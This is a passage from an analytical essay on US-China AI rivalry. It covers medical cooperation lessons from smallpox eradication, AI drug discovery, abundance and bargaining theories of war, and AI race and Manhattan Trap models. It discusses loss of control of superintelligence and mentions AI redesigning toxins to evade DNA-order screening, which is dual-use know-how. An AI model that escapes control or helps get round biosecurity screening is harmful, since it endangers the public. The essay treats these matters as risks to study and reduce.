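The convention also made Western governments less watchful. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) recalls that they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets once the ban existed. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and drifted over nearby homes. That year a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous.

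Secret Soviet cheating defeated the Biological Weapons Convention but not the smallpox eradication campaign, because the convention was valuable only if the other side complied, and nobody could check that. The United States gained from eradication when people stopped catching smallpox, which health workers could check village by village, regardless of what a Soviet laboratory kept in its freezers.

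The two were not quite separate, however. Once the disease had gone, countries stopped vaccinating, and people born afterwards had no immunity, so any hidden stock of the virus became more dangerous. By 2002 the US government had decided to store enough vaccine for every American, as Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover mention in a commentary on Tucker and Zilinskas. If Johnson had known about the Soviet weapon in 1965, he would still have had good reason to fight a disease that was killing two million people a year, but his successors might have kept a larger reserve of vaccine.

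### Did the joint work ease other disputes?

Advocates of medical cooperation often hope that it will improve relations more widely. Hotez suggested in 2017 that joint vaccine research could help restore dialogue between the United States and Russia after their disputes over Ukraine and Syria, though he conceded that it was "not a panacea".

The smallpox campaign gives this hope little support. US-Soviet relations had improved during détente but were already getting worse when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the same month the commission confirmed eradication. Manela does not identify any territorial or military dispute that the campaign helped to settle.

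If anything, politics made medical cooperation possible. Zhdanov could go to Minneapolis because Nikita Khrushchev had adopted a policy of peaceful coexistence with the West. Political conflict could also halt cooperation. In 2009 the United States and Russia set up a presidential commission whose work included polio and malaria, but Washington suspended it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea.

Health work has sometimes continued despite very bad relations. The League of Nations helped Soviet Russia suppress typhus in the 1920s, years before Moscow joined the League, and smallpox vaccinators negotiated access to war zones in Nigeria and the Horn of Africa. These cases are a good reason to attempt a joint medical project with AI while Washington and Beijing disagree about nearly everything else, though they give no reason to expect that the project would bring the two governments closer on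 Taiwan.

### Knowledge that spreads and assets that stay at home

Published medical knowledge suits cooperation because one country's use of it leaves no less for the other. The means of turning that knowledge into treatment are harder to share. Patent owners can forbid others to make a drug, governments can keep patient records inside the country, and a factory filling one country's orders cannot fill another's at the same time.

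Smallpox vaccine was an old invention, so secrets and patents caused the campaign little trouble. The campaign was short of production capacity, and the Soviet Union had most of it. If the Soviet Union had withheld its 1.7 billion doses, the published method would have been no use until other factories were ready. A great power that wanted to use medicine as leverage today would look for the same kind of bottleneck.

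AI tools can also be open or closed. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers see where a drug might act. In 2022 the company and its partners made more than 200 million predictions free to everyone. The company restricted AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with drugs and other molecules. At first it offered only limited access through a website, and it later gave academics the model for non-commercial use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, then released an open model of the same kind, so the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 only modestly delayed wider access to such a tool.

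Data may be easier to hold back. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' genetic and health data to China. Chinese law limits what foreigners may do with human genetic material collected in China. Each government has a plausible reason, since such data could expose individuals or help a rival's industry. But these limits hinder research into rare diseases, which needs patients from as many places as possible.

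### What Washington and Beijing now permit

A 1979 agreement is the official basis for cooperation between American and Chinese scientists. The two governments renewed it for five years in December 2024, but *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the agreement now covers only basic research. The Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* lists AI and quantum computing among the technologies the agreement excludes. The renewed agreement also has stronger rules on sharing data reciprocally, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*.

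Few people noticed when the text of the renewed agreement, which runs to 2029, came out the following April. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* argues that the agreement still gives scientists a usable framework. That is probably right for a study of how a virus enters a cell. A project to build an AI model that designs drugs against the virus would have much more trouble, because it would develop AI, one of the technologies the agreement excludes.

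American policy increasingly treats biotechnology as a contest. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, warned that China was moving towards dominance of the field and urged the government to spend at least $15 billion on it over five years. In December 2025 Congress included a version of the BIOSECURE Act in the annual defence law. It restricts federal agencies from buying from "biotechnology companies of concern" or funding work that relies on them. The White House budget office has until December 2026 to publish a list of these companies.

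Western drug companies, by contrast, have been buying rights to Chinese drugs, because Chinese laboratories can produce promising drugs quickly and Chinese hospitals can recruit patients for early trials at lower cost. In 2025 Pfizer agreed to pay the Chinese company 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront for rights to an experimental cancer drug. BIOSECURE does not forbid such deals. They let American patients benefit from Chinese research, but they also finance the Chinese industry that worries the commission. The problem of relative gains arises again here, but the companies decided that the absolute gains were worth having.

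The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also lost the WHO as a place to meet. The United States left in January 2026, a year after Trump ordered the withdrawal. China had already promised the organisation an extra $500 million over five years. Manela judged that cooperation over smallpox would have been unlikely without the neutral ground that the WHO provided. The WHO still has its laboratories and its other members, and Americans can still talk to Chinese doctors elsewhere.

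The same split affects the pandemic agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. China supported it, Russia abstained, and the United States had withdrawn from the talks. The agreement is meant to help countries prevent outbreaks and share vaccines. Negotiators left the hardest issue, how countries that supply samples of dangerous microbes will share in the resulting medicines, to a separate annex. States could not sign the agreement until they had adopted that annex, and the agreement needs sixty ratifications to take effect. It therefore offers Washington and Beijing no joint programme for AI in medicine.

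Their direct talks have not filled the gap. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September, including a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, joint police work against new drugs of abuse and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The list does not mention disease, though the dialogue on AI's benefits could cover medicine if either government raised it.

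### What AI has changed in medicine

AI has begun to produce drugs that work in patients, though the trials are still few. One of the clearest results is for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a company with operations in the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging because the disease normally gets worse. But the trial was designed mainly to test safety, and each group had fewer than twenty people.

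Larger trials have tested zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that American chemists designed with extensive computer modelling. The Japanese company Takeda reported in December 2025 that the pill beat placebo in two late-stage trials. AI's share of the credit is debatable, because the modelling relied heavily on physics. The American company Recursion used AI to look for new uses of existing compounds and took one into trials for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, but dropped it in May 2025 because longer treatment had not confirmed the early signs of benefit.

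AI has shortened the search for drug candidates more than the testing that follows. Insilico says it took about eighteen months to get from a target to a molecule ready for preclinical work, a stage that often takes several years, but a trial that follows patients for a year still takes a year. If good candidates become easy to find, medicine will be limited by the supply of hospitals, trial volunteers and factories, which are what a government can most easily keep for its own citizens. Better AI could therefore give the two countries more to share and a greater ability to withhold it.

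An AI model that predicts which proteins attach to human cells can help someone design a medicine or make a microbe more dangerous. General chatbots pose a different risk because they can explain difficult laboratory work to people without training. An attacker would still need materials and practical skill, but both kinds of model may reduce the expertise required.

Some recent work shows how close AI's medical uses in biology are to its harmful ones. In 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. As a precaution, the model's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. The same year, a team led by Microsoft found that AI could alter the designs of known toxins to evade the screening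 software used by companies that make DNA to order. The team gave those companies a fix before publishing, but the corrected software still missed a few of the altered designs.

Rivals could share that sort of correction, since a terrorist might order DNA in either country, but they might not share the model that exposed the weakness. As Ovchinnikov's quip suggests, a laboratory that wants government money may find it easier to advertise its model's uses for the army than for patients. A joint medical programme would give scientists another source of funding, but also a respectable reason to acquire equipment and data with military uses.

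The smallpox campaign suggests that the United States and China could exchange finished vaccines, outbreak samples and trial results while each kept its most capable biological models to itself. Henderson's laboratories could test a batch of Soviet vaccine without seeing the rest of the Soviet programme, and an American regulator can test a Chinese drug without a copy of the AI that designed it. It would be much harder for either country to check the other's promise never to use such an AI on a dangerous virus.

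## Would abundance from AI make rivals less willing to fight?

Rivals could share smallpox vaccine easily because protecting one country took nothing away from another. Land, oil and money are different, since at any moment one country can have more only if another has less. The engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote some of the first books on nanotechnology, thinks AI could make rivals willing to share even these. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argued that countries expecting resources to grow a thousandfold would have little reason to fight over how to divide them.

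### A secure share of a much larger total

Drexler expects AI to automate research, including the research that improves AI, and then production. Output could rise far faster than the few percent a year that governments plan for. He calls futures in which almost everyone is better off than today "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

Suppose two parties each hold half of everything. While the total is fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other falls to 30 percent of its starting wealth, so they still have strong reason to fight. But if the total grows a thousandfold, even a party with only 10 percent of it has 200 times what it started with.

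Drexler measures the value of wealth to its owner by its base-10 logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount. Raising a party's share from 50 to 90 percent therefore adds 0.26, however large the total is. If the total grows by 50 percent, a party that keeps half gains only 0.18 from the growth, less than it would gain from the larger share. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that keeps half gains 3, about 92 percent of the 3.26 it would gain if it also raised its share to 90 percent.

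Trying to take everything also provokes resistance. Drexler argues that, given the risk of conflict, the attempt makes a party worse off on average, so it should aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

### When would a gamble still pay?

Suppose two equal powers each have 1 unit of wealth. If they fight, the winner doubles its share and the loser keeps a tenth of what it has today. With logarithmic utility and no growth, a contest pays only if the chance of winning, p, satisfies

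p ln 2 + (1 − p) ln 0.1 > ln 1

which means p must exceed 0.77. Now suppose AI multiplies wealth a thousandfold for both sides if they keep the peace, and for the winner if they fight, while the loser still ends up with a tenth of today's wealth. The condition becomes

p ln 2,000 + (1 − p) ln 0.1 > ln 1,000

and p must exceed 0.93.

By contrast, a government with linear utility, which values each extra unit as much as the last, would gamble at roughly even odds however rich AI made it. Its threshold is 0.47 without growth and 0.50 with it. Drexler's argument therefore depends on diminishing returns.

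The result also depends on the loser missing out on the growth. The table gives the chance of winning above which a contest is worthwhile, and this threshold goes back to 0.77 if the defeated power ends up with a tenth of what peace would have given it. A defeated power could realistically share in the growth, since West Germany and Japan were rich within a generation of losing the Second World War.

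| Growth | Logarithmic utility, loser misses the growth | Logarithmic utility, loser shares in it | Linear utility, loser misses the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Tenfold | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Thousandfold | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Drexler returned to the subject in a 2024 essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where he acknowledged that logarithms are a crude guide. A logarithmic scale treats doubling an income of $100,000 as equal to doubling one of $100 million, but most people would care far more about the first. This strengthens his case only for someone who faces one enormous change and judges it from today's position. People who get rich gradually judge each gain against what they already have. Average income worldwide has risen more than tenfold since 1800, and governments have not lost interest in territory. Drexler could fairly answer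 that nobody in 1800 was deciding whether to put the whole gain at risk. But if AI took thirty years to deliver its thousandfold growth, successive governments might also experience it as a series of smaller gains.

The research organisation Forethought applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do nearly all human intellectual work. In the paper's example, each country has 10 units now, and one of them will eventually gain a lead large enough to take 10,000, leaving the other with 1. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Both prefer the equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. If one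 country's chance is 99 percent, a deal is still possible, but that country would insist on at least 91 percent of the total.

The paper also argues for making such a deal early. It measures the gain from a deal as the share of the total left over after each side has received as much as it could expect from gambling on a win. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, this gain is 60 percent of the total. If that chance rises to 95 percent, the gain falls by 23 points to 37 percent, but if it drops to 85 percent, the gain rises by only 15 points to 75 percent. News could move the odds either way, so waiting reduces the gain on average. The trailing country has the most reason to settle soon, while the leader may hold out for better terms.

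All of this assumes that the two governments agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 63 percent of the total, and no division could satisfy both.

Great wealth might also weaken the diminishing returns that the argument needs. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that people who have satisfied their ordinary appetites will spend the rest on whatever they can never get enough of, which could be charity but could also be an ideology, monuments to themselves or outdoing a rival. They estimate that billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes earn in a year. This is weak evidence about governments, since they call it only suggestive even about individuals. MacAskill adds, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best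 future?*, that groups that value resources linearly are much less likely to find trades that benefit both. A government that wanted its political system to cover as much of the world as possible would be close to the last column of the table.

### Goods that do not grow

However much output grows, only one country can be the leading power, and only one can govern a disputed island. Drexler answers that everyone can gain while keeping their present rank. In his example, billionaires build starships while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people content with their rank, but China does not want to stay second. The 2024 essay concedes that the value people put on power over others "remains problematic".

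He was more confident about territory. In 2018 he predicted that people who expected abundance would find it absurd to fight over resources in the South China Sea. He may be right about the fish and gas, but governments also want the sea for reasons that cheap energy would not remove: they want naval access and control of shipping, and they regard the sea as theirs.

Abundance could even make a small war more tempting. Suppose fighting over an island would use up 0.1 units of wealth and put nothing else at risk. Measured by the natural logarithm of wealth, the loss would be 0.105 for a state with 1 unit and 0.0001 for a state with 1,000. If the richer state wants the island just as much, the material loss is only about a thousandth as strong a reason not to fight. Deaths would be as hard to bear as ever, although robots might replace many of the soldiers. If the war could grow until it threatened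 everything, the earlier calculation would apply and wealth would be a reason for caution. The effect of abundance therefore depends a good deal on whether leaders think they can keep a war small.

AI might also create new things to compete for. An episode of Forethought's interview podcast discussed a race to industrialise the solar system, in which orbital slots would be scarce and the first country to arrive would have an advantage.

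O'Hanlon (2025), writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks governments must first ease the major territorial disputes among great powers, because otherwise the rest of his agenda, including reducing the risks of AI, will be very difficult. He believes some causes of these rivalries can be addressed. If he is right, governments would need to ease disputes such as the one over Taiwan first, rather than wait for abundance to make them seem trivial.

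### Rich trading partners have fought before

Europeans heard a milder version of Drexler's argument before the First World War. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because the wealth of industrial countries lay in credit and commerce, which an invader would ruin by trying to seize. Four years later Britain and Germany went to war, even though they were among each other's best customers. Angell had called war futile, though his critics have often accused him of calling it impossible. The state of Europe's economies in 1918 supports his claim, but the futility of the war had not been enough to prevent it.

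Scholars disagree about what the outbreak of war in 1914 shows about trade and peace. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that economic ties had restrained the closely connected powers in earlier crises, and that the crisis that led to war began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which were less integrated. Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), put more weight on expectations. A state that depends on imports has reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but may fight if it expects to be cut off. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which stopped the supply in 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

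Copeland's point is important for AI because a state may expect its rival to keep the abundance for itself. Suppose a state would stay at 1 unit in peace while its rival grew, but could win 2,000 by fighting. With logarithmic utility, it gains from a contest if its chance of winning is above 0.23, compared with 0.77 when neither side grew. Abundance therefore discourages war only for a state that expects to receive some of it, and gives a state that expects to be excluded more reason to fight.

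*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) found a related gap in the standard models, which predict that a rising state will avoid war because peace lets it keep getting stronger. Yet Germany and Japan were weaker than their opponents and still rising when they started the Second World War. A rising state has less reason to wait if it thinks others can stop its rise.

Statistical studies of trade and war have reached opposite conclusions. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) found that from 1950 to 1985, pairs of states with more trade relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied 1870 to 1938, measured how much of each country's total trade was with the other, and found more disputes between closely linked pairs. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because companies also avoid trading with countries their own may soon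 fight. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article that proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, relies on the idea that trade promotes peace because countries gain so much more from it than from war. The article seems to state this more confidently than the evidence allows.

The longer record is mildly encouraging. According to an estimate posted with *The puzzle of war*, an online discussion of why states fight, the share of the world's population killed in conflict each year roughly halved every century from 1400 to 2000. But the date explained only about 8 percent of the variation in that share, and the twentieth century, the wealthiest of the period, had two world wars.

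### Why rivals fight although both lose by it

War destroys lives and property, so in principle two governments could always do better by agreeing on the likely result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, the stronger has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses of 0.1 from fighting. The stronger state can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war and the weaker 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

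Fearon measures costs relative to the value of what is in dispute, so the model can include abundance. If AI made the prize seem trivial and raised each side's relative cost to 0.3, the range of acceptable divisions would widen to between 0.3 and 0.9. If the prize was an island and new wealth made war easy to afford, each side's relative cost might fall to 0.02 and the range would narrow to between 0.58 and 0.62. In every case, both sides prefer some peaceful division to war. They already had something to gain from peace before AI made them richer, so something else has to explain why they would fight.

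One explanation for war is that rivals disagree about who would win. If the stronger state puts its chance at 0.6, the weaker puts its own at 0.65, and each expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting, they demand at least 0.5 and 0.55 of that value, which add up to more than the whole. They could compare information, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a real advantage can destroy it. Fearon notes that before the war of 1904, Japan could not have explained to Russia how it planned to win without making victory less likely. A state whose secret AI system had found flaws in an enemy's networks would face the same problem.

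Fearon was less persuaded that some prizes cannot be divided, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war with Spain. Nationalism has since made such sales much harder. A country enriched by AI could offer more money, but this would not help if the other country's public refused to sell at any price.

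Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. For example, the two states could draw lots for the island, with the stronger state having a 60 percent chance of winning. The draw would be worth 0.6 to the stronger state and 0.4 to the weaker, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. But if the weaker state lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 0.3 from fighting. So although both states would prefer the draw to war, neither could trust the other to accept the result.

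Powell also doubted that better information always prevents war. In 1939, Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted and less willing to give it to him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

### A rival that is growing stronger

Peace is hardest to arrange when one side expects to become much more powerful. Suppose the stronger state's chance of winning a war will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9, perhaps because its AI is improving faster, and that each side would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting, whether now or later. After the rise, the stronger state will accept no less than 0.8 of that value, leaving the weaker state at most 0.2. The weaker state can expect 0.3 by fighting now, so it may attack, even though both would do better with a permanent division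 that gave the stronger state 0.65 and the weaker state 0.35. The stronger state would promise that division today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it had become more powerful.

The stronger state might try to compensate the weaker one immediately. If both value each round at 0.9 times the one before, the current round makes up a tenth of the total value. Receiving everything this round and 0.2 in every later round would then be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to the weaker state, still less than the 0.3 it could expect from fighting now. Compensation could work if the shift in power were smaller. If the stronger state's chance of winning rose only to 0.65, it could later hold the weaker state to 0.25, but giving up everything now would raise the weaker state's average to 0.325, enough to keep the peace.

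Powell concluded that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. Fearon stresses that a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. This is worrying for the years before transformative AI, when power might shift quickly before the wealth arrives. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, will intensify as AGI approaches.

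Even so, the prospect of abundance would help with the commitment problem. Suppose two powers have equal wealth today, and the weaker one has a 40 percent chance of winning everything if it fights now. If it lost, it would keep a tenth of its current wealth. If it keeps the peace, it would have a fifth of the total, unless its rival used its new strength to reduce it to that same tenth. With logarithmic utility and no growth, the weaker power must be about 86 percent confident of keeping its fifth before peace is the better choice. With thousandfold growth, about 48 percent is enough, because a fifth of the total would be 400 times its current wealth.

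Peace then requires much less trust, but 48 percent is still a lot of confidence to have in a rival that could take everything, and growth does not make the rival more trustworthy. Drexler's answer is that states could build purely defensive systems, so that a richer neighbour need not be a threat. The 2024 essay states this as a conclusion and says that exploring it in depth is beyond its scope. This is the weakest step in the argument, because AI for defence looks so much like AI for attack.

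Whether rivals fight also depends on what kind of investment is shifting power between them. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), which Political Violence at a Glance discusses in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military programmes and few from ordinary economic growth. A rival that can see such a programme can deter it by threatening to strike first. War becomes likely when the rival cannot see what is happening and has to guess. AI fits this pattern badly, because a system that a company builds for commercial reasons could also change the military balance, and the company's government could keep the most capable version secret.

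### Could AI enforce the bargain?

Some writers think AI could supply the enforcer that rival states have always lacked. *Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay, imagines rivals handing control of their weapons to AI systems that follow agreed rules. It cites the American states as a precedent, since they gave up much of their military power to a federal government. The AI systems might inspect one another or jointly train a successor. Verification would only need to be good enough to make the agreement better than the alternative. The essay concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but it expects the higher stakes to push rivals towards negotiating as well. One reader objected that the essay had not shown that AI would improve coordination before it let one side take everything.

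Forethought's 2026 paper also considers less drastic methods. The two powers could grow in step, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations, so that no single betrayal would be decisive. This might require them to stay vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Drexler instead hopes that each side will be safe behind its own defences. Both approaches could work in theory, but a country halfway to a complete defence would alarm a rival that relied on mutual vulnerability.

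They could also sign a shorter agreement and renegotiate it later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, when its members would know more about what the continent's resources were worth. With AI, however, each side might race to become stronger before the review, and the original agreement could collapse in the meantime. The paper's assessment of whether any of these methods would hold is uncertain but leans hopeful. The paper also warns that leaders might find the most promising methods too strange to trust before one country is far enough ahead not to need a deal.

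## Is shared danger firmer ground for agreement than shared benefit?

Drexler expected rivals to cooperate because of AI's potential benefits. Other writers put more weight on its dangers. A country can pursue most of the benefits by itself. American companies, for example, can look for new drugs whatever China does. But a country cannot protect itself alone from a rival's accident, however careful its own laboratories are, so each government has a selfish reason to care how safely the other works.

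### How a common harm changes the game

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides earn 3 if they wait and 1 if they race, while a lone racer earns 5 and leaves its rival with 0. Now subtract a common harm, d, from both sides' payoffs whenever anyone races. The harm is the chance that racing causes a disaster, multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. A government's payoffs become:

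| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | 3 | −d |
| **Government races** | 5 − d | 1 − d |

If d is below 2, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. If d is above 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Racing alone then earns less than the 3 from waiting together, so a government that expects its rival to wait would rather wait too. If it expects its rival to race, it would still race, because 1 − d is better than −d.

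Let p be the chance that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 3p − (1 − p)d and racing is worth 5p + (1 − p) − d, so waiting is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/(d − 1)

A government that puts d at 3 waits if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will wait too. At d = 5, a 25 percent chance is enough. But a government that puts d at 1.5 never waits, because even if it were certain that its rival would wait, its payoff would be 3.5 from racing and only 3 from waiting.

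Small differences of opinion about the danger can therefore decide whether a government races. Suppose two governments agree that losing control of AI would do each of them 30 units of harm. If one thinks a race carries a 10 percent chance of this, its expected harm from a race, d, is 3. If the other thinks the chance is 5 percent, its d is 1.5. The less worried government would race even if inspectors proved that its rival was waiting.

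Shared danger is firmer ground for agreement than shared benefit because the danger depends on what the rival does. A benefit could support agreement equally well if both governments had to wait to get it. Adding 3 to the payoff from joint waiting has the same effect on their choices as subtracting 3 from every other outcome. But few of AI's benefits depend on joint restraint, and racing might even bring some cures sooner.

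Rivalry can still outweigh shared danger, because a common harm doesn't change the gap between the two sides. If a government values its lead over its rival as much as its own payoff, racing alone is worth 10 − d to it, where d is the expected harm, and it would consider waiting only if d exceeded 7. If a disaster would reduce each side's payoff by 30, its probability would have to be more than 23 percent.

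The model also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each added its own harm of 3, a joint race would be worth −5 and waiting alone −3, so a government would do better to stop even if its rival carried on. Adding the harms seems right for many separate small accidents but wrong for a single uncontrolled system that could ruin everyone, because one careless laboratory would be enough to cause that.

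### Why racers cut corners

The harm also depends on how the racers behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

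A team earns 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. When μ is low, skill matters little and a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. Nobody negotiates in this model, and each team simply picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others do. For μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

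| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

As expected, less enmity makes the race safer. More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because each team must then choose one level of care for every situation it might be in. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. At an enmity level of e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 runs a 50 percent chance of disaster, and one ahead by 0.1 runs a 90 percent chance.

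This is awkward for arms control, where information is usually seen as reassuring. Both governments can already see from public rankings that the best Chinese models are only months behind. But an inspector could report whether a laboratory had finished its safety tests without revealing how capable its models were, and that kind of information doesn't count as harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They also acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

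The same model gives some support to the case for a longer American lead, since a leader far enough ahead can be perfectly careful and still stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do more safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this works only if Washington uses its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. The strategy also requires China to stand by while the lead grows.

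### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) answers this kind of proposal by accepting its premises. People who want to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

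Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous. A rival that saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack data centres before the system was finished. Keeping the project secret would be very hard, and spies who got in could also steal the work and erase the lead. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. It would probably also have improved very fast, leaving them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end American democracy.

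They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees a chance of just over 11 percent that its rival will too, so inspection could be far from perfect and still give it enough confidence to do so.

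That low figure depends heavily on the 0 assigned to holding back alone. If superintelligence gives its owner command of everyone else, holding back alone should be a catastrophe. If the 0 is changed to −50, the government needs an 86 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. A joint race would then probably be worth less than 1, which would lower the figure again, but the case for loose inspection is still weaker than the illustration suggests.

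Katzke and Futerman use another example to show why shared danger alone is not enough for agreement. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead, knowing that it might destroy everyone. If inspections cut the chance that China would build superintelligence to 5 percent, holding back would become the safer choice.

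They are fairly hopeful about such inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, even though military and civilian AI are generally hard to tell apart. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably make this possible in the long run, so an agreement based on counting data centres might work only for a while.

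Other game theorists doubt that the trust dilemma is the only game the two countries could be playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) found that countries tend to race when the benefit of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation is more stable. This agrees with the simple model of common harm. However, the paper assumes that both countries perceive the same risk, so it leaves out the case where only one government is frightened.

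*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, as one of four possibilities. It expresses the harm from losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a country races and wins. In this model, if the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is moderate, both countries race when C is below about 0.76. They are in a stag hunt when C is between 0.76 and 2.16, and above 2.16 each pauses whatever the other does.

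The fourth possibility appears when one country is ahead. Suppose that the leader would have a 75 percent chance of winning if both countries made the same choice, and that C is 1. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the trailing country races to catch up. The trailing country would pause too only if C were at least 1.64, so it would have to be more frightened than the leader. This counts against the hope among some Americans that China would follow their example.

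The model favours pausing in one respect, because a country that "pauses" can still win, and with no risk. Such a country is really developing AI slowly and perfectly safely. Two of the authors also have a stake in the question, since they work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Their opponents include the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which Roussel and colleagues report warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

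### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

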